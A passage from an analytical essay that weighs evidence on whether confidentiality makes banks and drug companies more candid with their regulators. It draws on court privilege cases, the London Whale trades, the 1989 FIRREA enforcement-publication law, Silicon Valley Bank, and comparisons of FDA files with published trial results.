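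Ginsburg also cited precedent, a 1939 decision that examiners' reports had been privileged "by unbroken custom". A long custom shows that officials wanted secrecy, but it can't show what banks would have said without it, and because this one was unbroken, there was no period without secrecy to use for comparison. Fleet and three banking trade groups also filed a joint brief. They knew how bankers behave, but they had an obvious interest in keeping the reports from shareholders.

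In *Overby v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty*, decided in 1955, the acting Treasury secretary swore that banks would become reluctant to give the Comptroller information if courts could order the production of examination reports. Mathewson reproduces the affidavit, which gives no example of a bank that had held back information. The acting secretary was also trying to keep examination reports out of that lawsuit.

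The same affidavit also argued for secrecy because the public would misunderstand the reports and harm the banks. Fear of bank runs is probably older than the concern about candor. Mathewson retells a 1908 account of a New York newspaper that reported a theft by a bank employee and said accountants were working secretly at night to measure the loss. The employee was on sick leave and the supposed accountants were workmen repairing the fixtures, but depositors ran on the bank anyway. AI developers have no depositors, so only the candor argument applies to them.

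The best historical evidence for the candor part of the argument may come from lending. During the Depression, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, lent money to struggling banks and then began publishing their names. According to Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's monetary history, which Mathewson cites, publication often led to runs, and banks in need of help became reluctant to borrow. That reluctance supports the premise that a weak bank fears the public more than the government. But a bank can't refuse an examination the way it could choose not to apply for a loan. Depositors also had no federal insurance at first, so they had much more reason to panic than most depositors do now.

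### A promise that banks can't count on

If secrecy makes banks more candid, it is presumably because they expect it to last. Epstein (2017) argues in *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* that they can't be sure it will. Epstein, a lawyer at Dorsey & Whitney, wants a stronger privilege, but the legal uncertainty is real.

It arises because judges, rather than Congress, created the privilege. Under the federal rules of evidence, a judge-made federal privilege applies in lawsuits based on federal law. Federal courts also hear some lawsuits based on state law, usually because the parties come from different states, and in those they apply state privilege law. The choice depends on the type of lawsuit, not on whether a federal or a state agency examined the bank.

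State laws vary widely. Delaware bars supervisory information from civil cases altogether. Washington lets a court release the relevant parts if the litigant can't get them elsewhere. Michigan's supreme court held in 1934 that a secrecy law did not stop state officers from testifying about what examiners had learned.

Banks can't be sure that a court will keep their examination records confidential. In *SBAV v. Porter Bancorp*, an investor suing under state law in a Kentucky federal court asked for FDIC and Federal Reserve examination records. The court decided that Kentucky law applied and did not treat such records as privileged, so the two agencies could not rely on a federal privilege. They asked the judge to reconsider, but the parties settled first, and the court vacated the ruling in December 2015.

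In *Fisher v. Ocwen*, by contrast, the expectation of secrecy proved wrong. The plaintiff sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, and sought records from West Virginia's bank regulator. The federal court in Texas accepted that West Virginia law would have kept the records secret and that everyone had communicated on that understanding. But because the lawsuit rested on federal law, the court applied the weaker federal privilege, found good cause and ordered disclosure.

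The bank can't defend the privilege itself, because only the regulator has standing to assert it. A banker deciding whether to volunteer a problem would have to guess who might sue, under which law and in which state, and whether the agency would go to court over the records. Epstein advises banks to consider the privilege laws of every state that regulates them and every state where they tend to be sued.

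Congress could fix this with a statute. It has done so for suspicious activity reports, in which banks tell the government about possible crimes, and courts protect those reports without exception in both state and federal cases. In 1999, Representative Bill McCollum introduced a bill to give examination records much stronger protection, claiming that banks were hesitant to be candid with regulators. The bill died in committee. If McCollum was right, banks were still hesitant after seven years of the court-made privilege, which was meant to encourage candor. But he was arguing for his own bill, and we can learn little from his claim about how often banks held back or what they withheld.

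The patchwork gives researchers a possible way to test the candor argument. If the argument is correct, banks that can expect strict secrecy should volunteer more bad news than similar banks that can't, and disclosure should fall after a ruling like the one in Kentucky. Nobody seems to have tested this. A good test would be hard, because many banks operate in several states and can't predict what type of lawsuit they will face, so the difference in expected secrecy may be small. The Kentucky ruling also lasted less than a year. Researchers would need to know what banks told examiners before being asked, and that information is itself CSI, so the agencies would have to run the study or open their files. Epstein argues that the leaks erode confidence in secrecy, but does not identify a bank that told its examiners less because of them.

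### Do examiners learn things that investors don't?

Economists have asked a related question, whether examinations uncover bad news that markets don't already have. In *The Information Content of Bank Examinations* (1998), Allen Berger and Sally Davies studied the stock prices of bank holding companies around examinations and concluded that downgrades reflected unfavorable private information about the banks. Robert DeYoung, Mark Flannery and colleagues found in a 2001 study of large banks' bonds that examinations contained information that bond prices reflected only some months later.

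So banks had bad news that investors lacked, and examiners learned of it. This fits the candor argument, but it fits equally well with examiners finding the problems in the loan files of banks that had told nobody, and we can't tell from prices which happened.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues come closer to separating the two in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, which studies the Federal Reserve's ratings of bank holding companies. They first predict each rating from public information alone. Six financial ratios account for about 68% of the variation in ratings, and adding the rest of the public regulatory data and market prices raises this only to 71%. They then examine what explains the gap between the actual rating and the predicted one, rounded to a whole grade.

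Some of the gap must reflect private information, because it shrinks when examiners have less access. The typical gap is about 15% smaller for banks more than 50 miles from the Federal Reserve's office, 12% smaller when the examination takes place off-site, and 20% smaller for publicly traded companies, about which the public knows more.

Some of the unexplained 30% reflects differences between examiners. An examiner who had been one grade tougher than predicted at other banks was about a quarter of a grade tougher at the current one, even after controls for the bank's finances and its usual rating. Ratings were also more lenient before crises and stricter after them. The 30% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of a rating comes from secret information. It could also understate what examiners learn, since private information that confirmed the public figures would leave no gap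 between the predicted and actual ratings.

The results on distance and on-site work suggest that examiners learn more by investigating than from what managers volunteer. Being in the building helps an examiner find problems, but a manager who wants to report one can telephone from 200 miles away. This evidence is only suggestive, since people may also say more face to face. Every bank in the sample reported under the same secrecy rules, so the comparison can't show how much the examiners would have learned without those rules.

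The study does show why a bank might hold back from its examiner even in private. A bank rated one grade worse than public data predicted had about 6% less in assets the following year than it otherwise would have had, and it held more capital. A poor rating can also restrict mergers.

### What JPMorgan didn't tell the OCC

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay. Its Chief Investment Office had built up the position in London, and other traders called the man behind it the "London Whale". The next year, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which describes what the OCC knew in unusual detail because it drew on records that would normally have stayed secret.

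The subcommittee found that the bank had not alerted the OCC to the nature and extent of the portfolio. It did not tell the OCC when the portfolio grew tenfold in 2011, or when it tripled in early 2012. Its routine reports left out data specific to the portfolio. When examiners asked questions, the bank gave blanket assurances and aggregate figures, and at first it denied having a problem valuing the trades.

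All of this went through a confidential channel, so the bank could have told the OCC about the portfolio without telling investors. Confidentiality was not enough to make it do so. The bank may have feared what its supervisor would do, which secrecy does not prevent. Or the information may not have been passed up within the bank, since the traders were also understating their losses to their own managers.

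The OCC did little to make concealment risky. It failed to notice when some of the monthly reports stopped arriving, and it did not follow up on repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. Journalists reported on the trades in April 2012, before the agency had grasped how large they were. In Berlin's model, a regulator with such a low chance of catching a lie is least likely to get the truth, unless it is willing to be very lenient.

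The JPMorgan scandal is strong evidence against the idea that banks will be open with examiners as long as what they disclose stays confidential. But one scandal can't show that secrecy has no effect. JPMorgan might have told even less to a supervisor that published everything, and portfolios that banks disclose in time don't lead to Senate hearings.

### What happened when the secrecy failed

A more recent episode offers a rough test of how banks respond when their supervisor fails to keep their information confidential. In February 2025, the OCC learned that hackers had broken into its email, gaining access to more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 messages going back to May 2023. Some of the messages contained sensitive information about banks' finances. That April, Banking Dive reported that JPMorgan had stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. BNY and Bank of America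 had reportedly paused as well. Citi had not, apparently because it didn't send classified information by email.

Some of the largest banks did restrict what they sent once confidentiality had failed, but the details make this weak support for the candor argument. According to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025), the banks were worried about security risks to their own computer networks. That concern differs from fear of shareholders or the press. The OCC said that its on-site examiners kept the access they needed, as PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* reports. The banks changed how they shared information, and there is no sign that they told on-site examiners less.

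The agencies responded in July 2026 by promising to send and store less highly sensitive material and to review more of it at the banks. They also promised to notify banks within 72 hours if someone compromised their data, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*. A binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours, but the regulators made their promise in a memo that nobody can enforce, as Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. A bank worried about leaks must therefore still rely heavily on its supervisor's promises.

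### Less secrecy, for the sake of better supervision

Critics of bank secrecy have mostly attacked its effect on regulators rather than examining whether it makes banks honest. Mathewson argued in 1986 that confidential supervision had not delivered the results its defenders expected, citing the 79 bank failures of 1984, a post-Depression record. Failures have many causes, so this is weak evidence about candor. In *Are Banking Regulators Special*, published in Banking Perspectives, the lawyer Margaret Tahyar traces the secret examination to a time when an examiner counted the cash in the vault and a rumor could start a panic. She acknowledges that examiners feel strongly about the need for candid conversation, but questions whether bank regulators should still be so different from other agencies. Peter Conti-Brown, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, made a blunter case against the system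 in a 2019 Brookings essay, *The curse of confidential supervisory information*.

In 2026, two of the agencies moved partway toward the critics' position. The OCC still holds that supervision needs a candid exchange of information, and that banks would become wary of sharing if what they said might become public. But it also says its current rules give confidentiality too much weight. Banks can't easily show examination findings to people who could help them fix a problem, and the rules' mention of criminal penalties has discouraged them from even asking permission.

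The OCC's proposal would let a bank share CSI without prior approval in six situations. The recipients would be:

- companies under common ownership with the bank
- firms that provide it with services
- candidates for senior executive jobs
- potential merger partners
- a merger partner's US-based lawyers and consultants
- trade associations and other nonprofits, for anonymized analysis across banks or for advocacy.

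All except the bank's affiliates would have to sign confidentiality agreements. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) proposes broadly similar permissions and notes that the agency already routinely approves many such requests.

The inclusion of merger partners is notable because a troubled bank might want to hide its problems from a potential buyer. The bank would still decide whether to share, but a buyer could treat a refusal as a bad sign, much as investors do in Prescott's argument when a bank stays silent about its rating. The OCC evidently thinks candor can survive this. It bases that judgment, like its claim that candor needs secrecy, on its supervisory experience and not on data.

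Both agencies would also loosen control of records that are at least 25 years old. The OCC would release such a record on request unless a FOIA exemption applied and there was also good cause to withhold it. The FDIC would instead let banks disclose information of that age, subject to privacy and trade secret laws and to any objection from the agency. A bank could presumably choose the files that make it look good, so the OCC's approach would be more useful to historians.

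The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will no longer apply, so disclosure poses very little risk of discouraging candor today. That seems right, but the same reasoning might justify a much shorter period. Few bankers deciding whether to mention a bad loan are likely to worry about how it will look in ten years. The OCC does not claim to have measured how many years must pass before the risk becomes small, and it asked the public whether a different limit would be better.

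Comments on both proposals closed on October 5, 2026, after the FDIC extended its deadline, and neither agency appears to have issued a final rule since. If the OCC adopts its version, files from the bank failures of the 1980s would become accessible. Researchers could then compare what those banks told their examiners, and when, with what investigators found after the banks collapsed.

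## Has secrecy made bank supervisors more lenient?

Secrecy has probably made bank supervisors somewhat more lenient. The best evidence comes from a 1989 law that made US regulators publish their enforcement orders, which are formal, binding instructions to a bank to correct a problem. Regulators then issued more orders and issued them sooner. But much else changed in the same years, and examination reports and ratings stayed secret. The law is therefore some evidence of how regulators act when the public can see what they do, but very little evidence of how banks would act if the public could read their admissions.

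### The failed attempt of 1985

US bank regulators have had the power to issue enforcement orders since 1966, and for more than 20 years they generally kept the orders secret. In the early 1980s, as bank failures mounted, FDIC chairman William Isaac began to argue that informed investors could help restrain risky banks. In May 1984, Continental Illinois collapsed with $40 billion in assets, then the largest failure in the FDIC's history.

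The following February, the FDIC proposed publishing a weekly list of the banks and bank employees cited in its enforcement actions. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the plan, according to Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*. The FDIC's board then voted unanimously for a narrower rule that covered only final actions and would start in January 1986. But the rule stalled after Isaac left that October, because the new chairman, William Seidman, wanted to wait until the OCC and the Federal Reserve would also publish their actions.

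The banks' main objection, as Kleymenova and Tomy describe it, was the old fear of runs, not a loss of candor.

Congress settled the matter in August 1989 with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which required bank regulators to publish every final enforcement order and any later change or termination. The law was mainly a response to a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which specialized in mortgages. In February 1990, the FDIC (1990) published its orders from the last five months of 1989, which included fines, cease-and-desist orders and terminations of deposit insurance.

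### How to find a secret order

To learn whether publication changed regulators' behavior, researchers need to know what orders regulators issued before 1989. Kleymenova and Tomy requested the old orders from the FDIC and the National Archives under FOIA, without success. But FIRREA, which required regulators to publish new orders, also required them to publish terminations. If a regulator lifted a secret 1987 order in 1991, the public termination notice gave the bank's name, the type of order and the date it was issued. The 2019 draft of the study drew on 193 of these notices. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that, for a later version, they also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 at the National Archives.

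The study covers only the most severe kinds of order. The 2019 draft compares early 1985 through mid-1989 with late 1989 through 1997, leaving out the quarter when the law took effect. Its main statistical model estimates the chance that a bank with no previous order will receive one in a given quarter. The model controls for the bank's size, capital, bad loans, profits and cash, to test whether a bank with the same published accounts was more likely to receive an order after the law than before it.

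### What regulators did once people could see it

The published version of *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) finds that regulators issued more orders after the change, intervened sooner and relied more on signals that the public could also observe. The main conclusions were much the same in the 2021 working paper, but the numbers changed between earlier versions.

For example, in the 2020 version, which Chicago Booth summarizes, a bank with a high share of bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with a low share (at the 25th) before FIRREA, and 1.75 times as likely afterward. The 2019 draft had put these ratios at 1.27 and 1.81, so the estimated increase was about half as large in the 2020 version.

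The 2019 draft also reports that while orders were secret, a well-capitalized bank was almost as likely to receive one as an otherwise similar bank with thin capital. After orders became public, the well-capitalized bank was 55% as likely to receive one.

The ratios are consistent with two readings. Secrecy may have let regulators tolerate banks that were visibly weak. Once orders were public, a journalist could look up a failed bank's capital and ask why nobody had acted. But regulators may also have given public signals more weight because they paid less attention to what examiners found in private. Kleymenova and Tomy note Goldstein and Sapra's warning that regulators may collect less private information when outsiders can observe their actions. If this happened, a frank confidential report would have become less useful, because regulators would have been acting on what everybody could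 already see.

The study's most persuasive finding, in its 2020 version, is that after FIRREA regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with more newspapers per resident, and intervened there 31% faster. A national crisis or a new legal power would have affected banks in every county, so it can't easily explain why regulators changed more in those counties. The test is imperfect because counties with many newspapers per resident may be small or rural, and their banks may have gone through the 1980s differently.

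Publicity also changed how regulators wrote. The average order had 46% more words and required another 5.5 years of education to understand, according to Chicago Booth. Orders also contained more boilerplate. Regulators who expect outsiders to judge their work may write to protect themselves, which doesn't help the banker who has to carry out the order.

### What happened to the banks

The 2022 article finds that uninsured deposits fell at banks with public orders, especially when the news covered them. The 2019 draft puts the fall at about 25% relative to banks of similar size in the same area that had no order. That probably overstates the effect of publicity, since banks under orders were in worse condition and some depositors would have left anyway. The draft also makes a fairer comparison, between banks under public orders and banks under secret ones, and finds that publicity reduced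 a bank's total deposits by 3% to 7%.

In the 2020 version, banks under public orders were also 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks under secret orders, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, even though their capital ratios had improved relative to banks without orders.

The way the researchers found the secret orders may have exaggerated this difference. If a bank received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988, no regulator published a notice ending the order. The orders found through notices therefore tend to be for banks that survived until the law took effect, which makes banks under secret orders seem less likely to fail than they were. The orders from the National Archives don't have this problem, but they are only some of the orders from two years.

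Faster failure may not be bad for the public either, because a failing bank can lose more money the longer it stays open. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) study this in *Supervising Failing Banks*. Some banks alternate between state examiners and federal ones, who are usually stricter. The researchers compare those that happened to be due for a federal examination when the 2008 financial crisis began with those due for a state one. The two groups had looked much alike at the end of 2007.

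Stricter supervision early in the crisis made a bank about three percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%. Among banks that failed, it brought the failure forward by about 430 days and reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund, which averaged 22% of the bank's assets, by about 9% of assets. The saving is uncertain because the estimate rests on only 116 failures. Loan growth from 2008 to 2013 was also about six percentage points lower at strictly supervised banks. Some of the loans they didn't make may have been bad ones, but Correia and colleagues think credit probably became harder to get.

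Leniency can be expensive, but it isn't always a mistake. Secrecy can't explain why state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, because both kept their ratings confidential.

### Reasons for doubt

Besides requiring regulators to publish their orders, FIRREA expanded their power to issue them, raised the fines they could impose and made it easier to end a bank's deposit insurance. The savings and loan crisis was also still going on, so there were more troubled banks to discipline. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee soon after the law passed, the FDIC said it expected to bring more enforcement actions because its expanded powers covered more parties.

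Kleymenova and Tomy tried to separate these causes in several ways. They found similar results when they compared the secret period with 1994 to mid-1998, after the worst of the crisis, and when they allowed for each bank's distance from its regulator's office and for how lenient its state's regulators were. In the 2022 article, they report that the findings also held after checks for the savings and loan crisis and for competition from thrifts. These checks make it less likely that the crisis alone explains the results, but Kleymenova and Tomy concede in the 2019 draft that greater regulatory resources may have played a part.

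The missing orders worry me more than the crisis does, as a problem for the claim that regulators issued more of them.

The FDIC told Congress that it had begun 236 formal enforcement actions in 1987 and 223 in 1988, a total of 459. The 2019 draft used 193 termination notices for all the agencies over a longer period. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the FDIC counted every kind of formal action and the draft counted only the most severe. Still, every secret order that left no record makes regulators in the secret period look more lenient than they were. The draft's estimate that an order became five times as likely after FIRREA is therefore hard to rely on. Missing orders alone would not explain the newspaper result.

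The study also leaves the candor argument largely untested. Examiners' reports and ratings remained secret throughout, and the researchers measured what regulators did, not how honest banks were with them. They mention that publicity might make banks less willing to cooperate, but don't test this. If regulators before 1989 had been lenient with banks in return for candor, as in Berlin's model, banks may have become less candid under the stricter regime.

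Publishing orders also does not guarantee that regulators stay strict. The three federal agencies took an average of 341 enforcement actions a year from 2017 to 2019, but only 263 a year from 2023 to 2025, according to a count by Brookings researchers reported in Banking Dive. The Federal Reserve's average fell from 81 to 42, while the OCC's rose slightly. The public could read final orders in both periods. The Brookings researchers see signs of lax supervision, though banks may have behaved better in the later period.

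### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It owned many bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and it relied on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw quickly when worried. The Federal Reserve supervised it, and investigators have since published much of what examiners learned in confidence.

The bank had set limits on how far its estimated economic value could fall if interest rates changed. The Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review found that examiners had identified breaches of those limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Bank Financial Disclosures* (2026) that in April 2022 the bank changed its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. This made its interest rate risk look smaller without reducing the risk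 on its balance sheet. GAO also reports that in November 2022, about four months before the bank failed, examiners found its risk simulations unreliable and told managers to fix them within a reasonable period.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to escalate their concerns. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rated the bank satisfactory until it received its first rating as a large bank, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). The Federal Reserve raised concerns in August 2021 but did not begin enforcement action until a year later, and it had gone no further when the bank failed, according to GAO's *After 2023 bank failures, here’s our roadmap improving bank oversight*. regreport.info's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23 may rest* (2024) reports that regulators had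 identified numerous problems as early as 2018 at both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend.

Investors knew less. Silicon Valley Bank's annual report for 2021 showed that higher interest rates would generally reduce its economic value, but its report for 2022 omitted that measure. Neither report mentioned that the bank had breached its own limits. Securities rules did not require the bank to report the measure, and whether a breach is important enough to disclose depends on the circumstances.

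The FDIC both held private information about Signature and reviewed the bank's public disclosures. FDIC examination documents show that Signature breached its limits on liquid assets between late 2020 and the third quarter of 2021. The bank then raised the limits, and examiners saw no clear reason for the change. In March 2022, it filed an annual report that described its liquidity policies in the same language as the year before. Because Signature had no holding company, the FDIC reviewed this report, and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not. GAO found that the FDIC's records of such reviews were spreadsheets noting whether each required section was there. FDIC staff explained that the agency's primary mission is to keep banks sound, not to protect investors.

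Banks can admit such breaches in public. GAO looked at four comparable companies that were still operating. One disclosed in its 2022 report that it had exceeded a similar limit and explained why it had decided not to act. But it had exceeded the limit by less than one percentage point, so this is weak evidence about whether a bank would voluntarily disclose a large breach.

Supervisors were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank, possibly because of capture, but publicity might not have saved the bank. Mehran and Spatt, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cite an estimate that it was effectively insolvent by September 2022 and ask why supervisors did not use its public regulatory data to value its bond holdings. Investors could have used the same data. Mehran and Spatt favor disclosure but concede that publishing the supervisors' assessments would probably not have helped here, because the assessments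 were inadequate.

### When supervisory findings leaked

Two leaks offer some evidence on whether publishing supervisors' findings causes runs. In October 2023, the press reported a leaked list of supervisory concerns about seven regional banks. In July 2024, another leak revealed that the OCC had rated 11 of 22 large banks only "fair" on operational risk and governance. Mehran and Spatt write on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that neither leak caused a run or disturbed the market, and they call the fear of runs a likely myth.

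That seems too strong. A rating of three out of five doesn't mean a bank is about to fail, and depositors can't tell from a count of 11 banks out of 22 which ones to leave. In an earlier post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Mehran and Spatt acknowledged that they had not examined whether the first leak hurt the banks' share or bond prices. The banks that regulators named after 1989 did lose deposits. The leaks show that some supervisory findings can become public without a panic, but not that the worst ones can.

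Publicity can also push a bank to fix a problem. US regulators raised concerns with Deutsche Bank in December 2013. The following July, the press reported that the bank had resisted the regulators, and its shares fell by 3%. The bank raised $11.5 billion in new equity that month, and two senior employees attributed the decision to a whistleblower's attempt to alert investors, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog recounts. Silicon Valley Bank had no such whistleblower, but Deutsche Bank was a very different company and may have needed the capital anyway.

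### Capture, caution or error?

The evidence for capture mainly concerns political influence. Thomas Lambert found in a 2019 study that regulators were nearly 44% less likely to begin enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The same post quotes a bank chief executive who said that downgrades came late "because many banks had political contacts". Lobbying may well make regulators more lenient, but the correlation could also arise because banks that lobby have better lawyers, commit fewer serious violations or differ in some other way.

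Caution could cause the same delays without any favors. Examiners told Mehran and Spatt that a downgrade without overwhelming evidence could bring a challenge from the bank's managers, and perhaps from the leaders of their own reserve bank. With large banks, supervisors sometimes repeatedly warn of a downgrade instead of downgrading the bank. Acting early brings an immediate argument, and secrecy keeps anyone outside the agency from noticing a delay. Some supervisors also said they had to defer downgrades without any objective reason, which sounds more like pressure from above than an examiner's own caution.

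Supervisors' errors matter most when failure is still years away. Correia and colleagues tested how well supervisors' ratings distinguish banks that later fail from banks that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For failures within a year, the secret ratings scored 0.96 and a model using financial statements scored 0.94. For failures four to five years away, the ratings scored 0.66 and the model scored 0.78. Supervisors can usually tell when a bank is about to fail, so ignorance is a poor explanation for delay at that stage. Earlier on, they may be lenient because they haven't recognized the danger, even when public financial statements point to it.

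The 1989 change helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Publishing an order gives a regulator no new information about the bank, so it should not have made regulators faster if they had been slow only because they failed to spot problems. To the extent that publicity did make them faster, they must have been holding back in some cases where they could have acted. But both a captured regulator and a cautious one might behave differently under public scrutiny, so the study doesn't show which was more common.

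In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo puts more weight on how supervision is organized. He led supervision at the Federal Reserve until 2017, so he has both inside knowledge and a record to defend. The problems at the banks that failed in 2023 lasted for years, under agency leaders appointed by both parties, so one administration's politics can't fully explain them. Secrecy makes it hard for Congress and the public to monitor the agencies, and even agency leaders struggle to monitor their own examiners. Until 2023, even the official reviews that follow bank failures overwhelmingly concerned small banks.

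Tarullo also points out that Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks. Without a standard, supervisors can defend almost any delay, but they look lenient after almost any bank failure. In 2024, GAO proposed requiring early action when a bank shows warning signs such as high interest rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management, even if its capital still looks adequate. This would leave supervisors less room for favors or hesitation. However, Tarullo warns that directing examiners more closely can discourage them from using their judgment. Examiners would also still have to decide when a bank's management is poor enough to require action.

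## Were confidential drug filings franker, and what did secrecy hide?

Drug companies tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) much more bad news than they tell the public. Secrecy may contribute, but it probably isn't the main cause. A company can't sell a drug without filing its trial results, the FDA usually knows about a trial before it starts, and FDA statisticians can check the results against the raw data. Drugs are also easier to study than banks, because the FDA's reviews of approved drugs eventually become public and researchers can compare what companies told the regulator with what they told everybody else.

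### What companies file, and who can read it

Before testing a new drug on people in the US, a company files an investigational new drug application. It contains animal data, manufacturing information and a protocol for each trial, which states in advance what the researchers will measure and how. If the trials go well, the company files a marketing application with full trial reports, data on individual patients and details of how it will make the drug.

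The FDA first checks whether a marketing application is complete enough to review, and sends a refuse-to-file letter if it isn't. Otherwise it reviews the application and either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter explaining why it will not approve the application as it stands.

How long the secrecy lasts depends on the material and on what happens to the drug:

- **Pending applications:** FDA rules generally bar the agency from revealing even that an application exists unless the company has already made this public.
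- **Approved drugs:** The FDA publishes its reviewers' medical and statistical assessments, sometimes with earlier letters to the company.
- **Trade secrets, such as manufacturing methods:** These stay confidential indefinitely, and an official who leaks them can face criminal charges.
- **Drugs that never win approval:** The files have usually stayed closed. Herder (2018), in *Reviving the FDA's Authority*, noted that the agency's openness initiatives covered only approved drugs and called the omission of complete response letters "puzzling".

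A company with a successful drug could therefore expect outsiders to read about its failed trials eventually. Until 2025, secrecy lasted longest for the drugs that the FDA had found reason to reject.

Anyone who wants to sell a drug must file an application with the FDA, whether or not the public can read it. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use to support an application. They must later report the results using the methods they specified beforehand, and submit the raw data for the agency's statisticians to reanalyze. The FDA can also inspect factories and trial sites. Knowingly lying to it is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and the agency can stop reviewing a company's applications if it finds a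 pattern of false data.

At least for trial results, the FDA is better placed than most regulators to catch lies and punish them heavily, so by Berlin's reasoning it has little need to offer leniency in exchange for honesty. It is less well placed when the relevant facts exist only in a factory's own records.

### The same trials in two records

Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with the medical literature. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. For each trial, they recorded whether the FDA had judged the result positive, negative or questionable, then searched for a journal article about it. If they couldn't find one, they asked the company.

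| FDA's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which appeared successful. The FDA had seen 74 and considered about half of them successful. Eleven articles presented a questionable or negative trial as positive by highlighting a result other than the one on the protocol's main measure, and nine of them left out the disappointing main result.

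The missing results also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, which allows comparisons between trials that used different scales. The average advantage was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. The drugs still beat the placebo on average, but by less than doctors had reason to believe from the journals.

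Medical devices show a similar gap. Lee Chang and colleagues looked for published versions of the trials behind 106 cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2010. According to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015), only about half of the trials had appeared in journals by the end of 2012. For 11% of the main outcomes the researchers compared, the journal's version differed substantially from the FDA's.

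### Why the gap doesn't show that secrecy worked

Companies reported failures in a confidential file and hid them in public, as a supporter of the candor argument could point out, but the two records differed in much more than confidentiality. Companies had to report to the FDA but could choose whether to publish in a journal. The FDA had the protocols, so it could notice if a trial disappeared or its main measure changed. Journal editors usually had neither the protocol nor the raw data, and they may have preferred to publish positive results. Turner and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the bias came from companies and researchers and how much from journals.

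The files weren't permanently secret. The researchers got the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and they found the other four on the FDA's website. The companies had disclosed their failed trials in files that would become partly public if the drugs were approved. This weakens the case for lasting secrecy, though not for all secrecy. Few doctors read FDA reviews, so a company might have accepted the disclosure of a failed trial deep in an FDA review but feared an article about it in a leading journal.

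The sample also includes only approved drugs. A company may be more willing to reveal a failed trial when it also has two good ones to submit. We can't tell from these 12 drugs how frank companies were about products that had no good trials.

A better clue is that journals reported antidepressant trials more accurately after the public rules became more like the FDA's. In 2005, leading medical journals began to publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 law made public registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. Journals had reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials (7 of 15) in line with the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for the older drugs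 by the 2022 paper's count. The journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit about half as much.

If candor required secrecy, companies should not have become more open with the public once the public could check on them. The improvement is uncertain, though. Five of the missing trials were of one drug, vilazodone, so one company's choices account for much of what remained unpublished. Lawsuits and bad publicity may also have changed companies' behavior even without the new rules. The government also enforced the law weakly, and by the time of the update it had failed to collect more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results.

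Turner and colleagues attribute the completeness of the FDA's record to the agency receiving protocols before trials take place, which stops companies from hiding a study or switching its outcomes afterward. A regulator that first hears about a test when the company chooses to report it would not have this advantage, even if the report were confidential.

### What companies left out when the FDA said no

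Until recently, the public usually learned why the FDA had turned down a drug only from the company that made it. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, checked how reliable the companies' accounts were. The researchers worked at the FDA, so they could read all 61 initial complete response letters that its drug center sent from August 2008 to June 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements and looked for matching ones in the companies' press releases.

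Company press releases matched 93 of the statements in the FDA's letters, or 14%. Companies issued no press release after 11 of the letters, and 13 of the releases matched nothing in the letter. The FDA called for a new clinical trial on safety or efficacy in 32 letters, and companies mentioned this in 19 of those cases. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the associated press releases mentioned this.

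These figures show more about what secrecy hid than about how frank the filings were. The letters contain the FDA's objections rather than admissions by the companies. The agency must have learned about the deaths largely from the companies' data, but the companies had to report those deaths.

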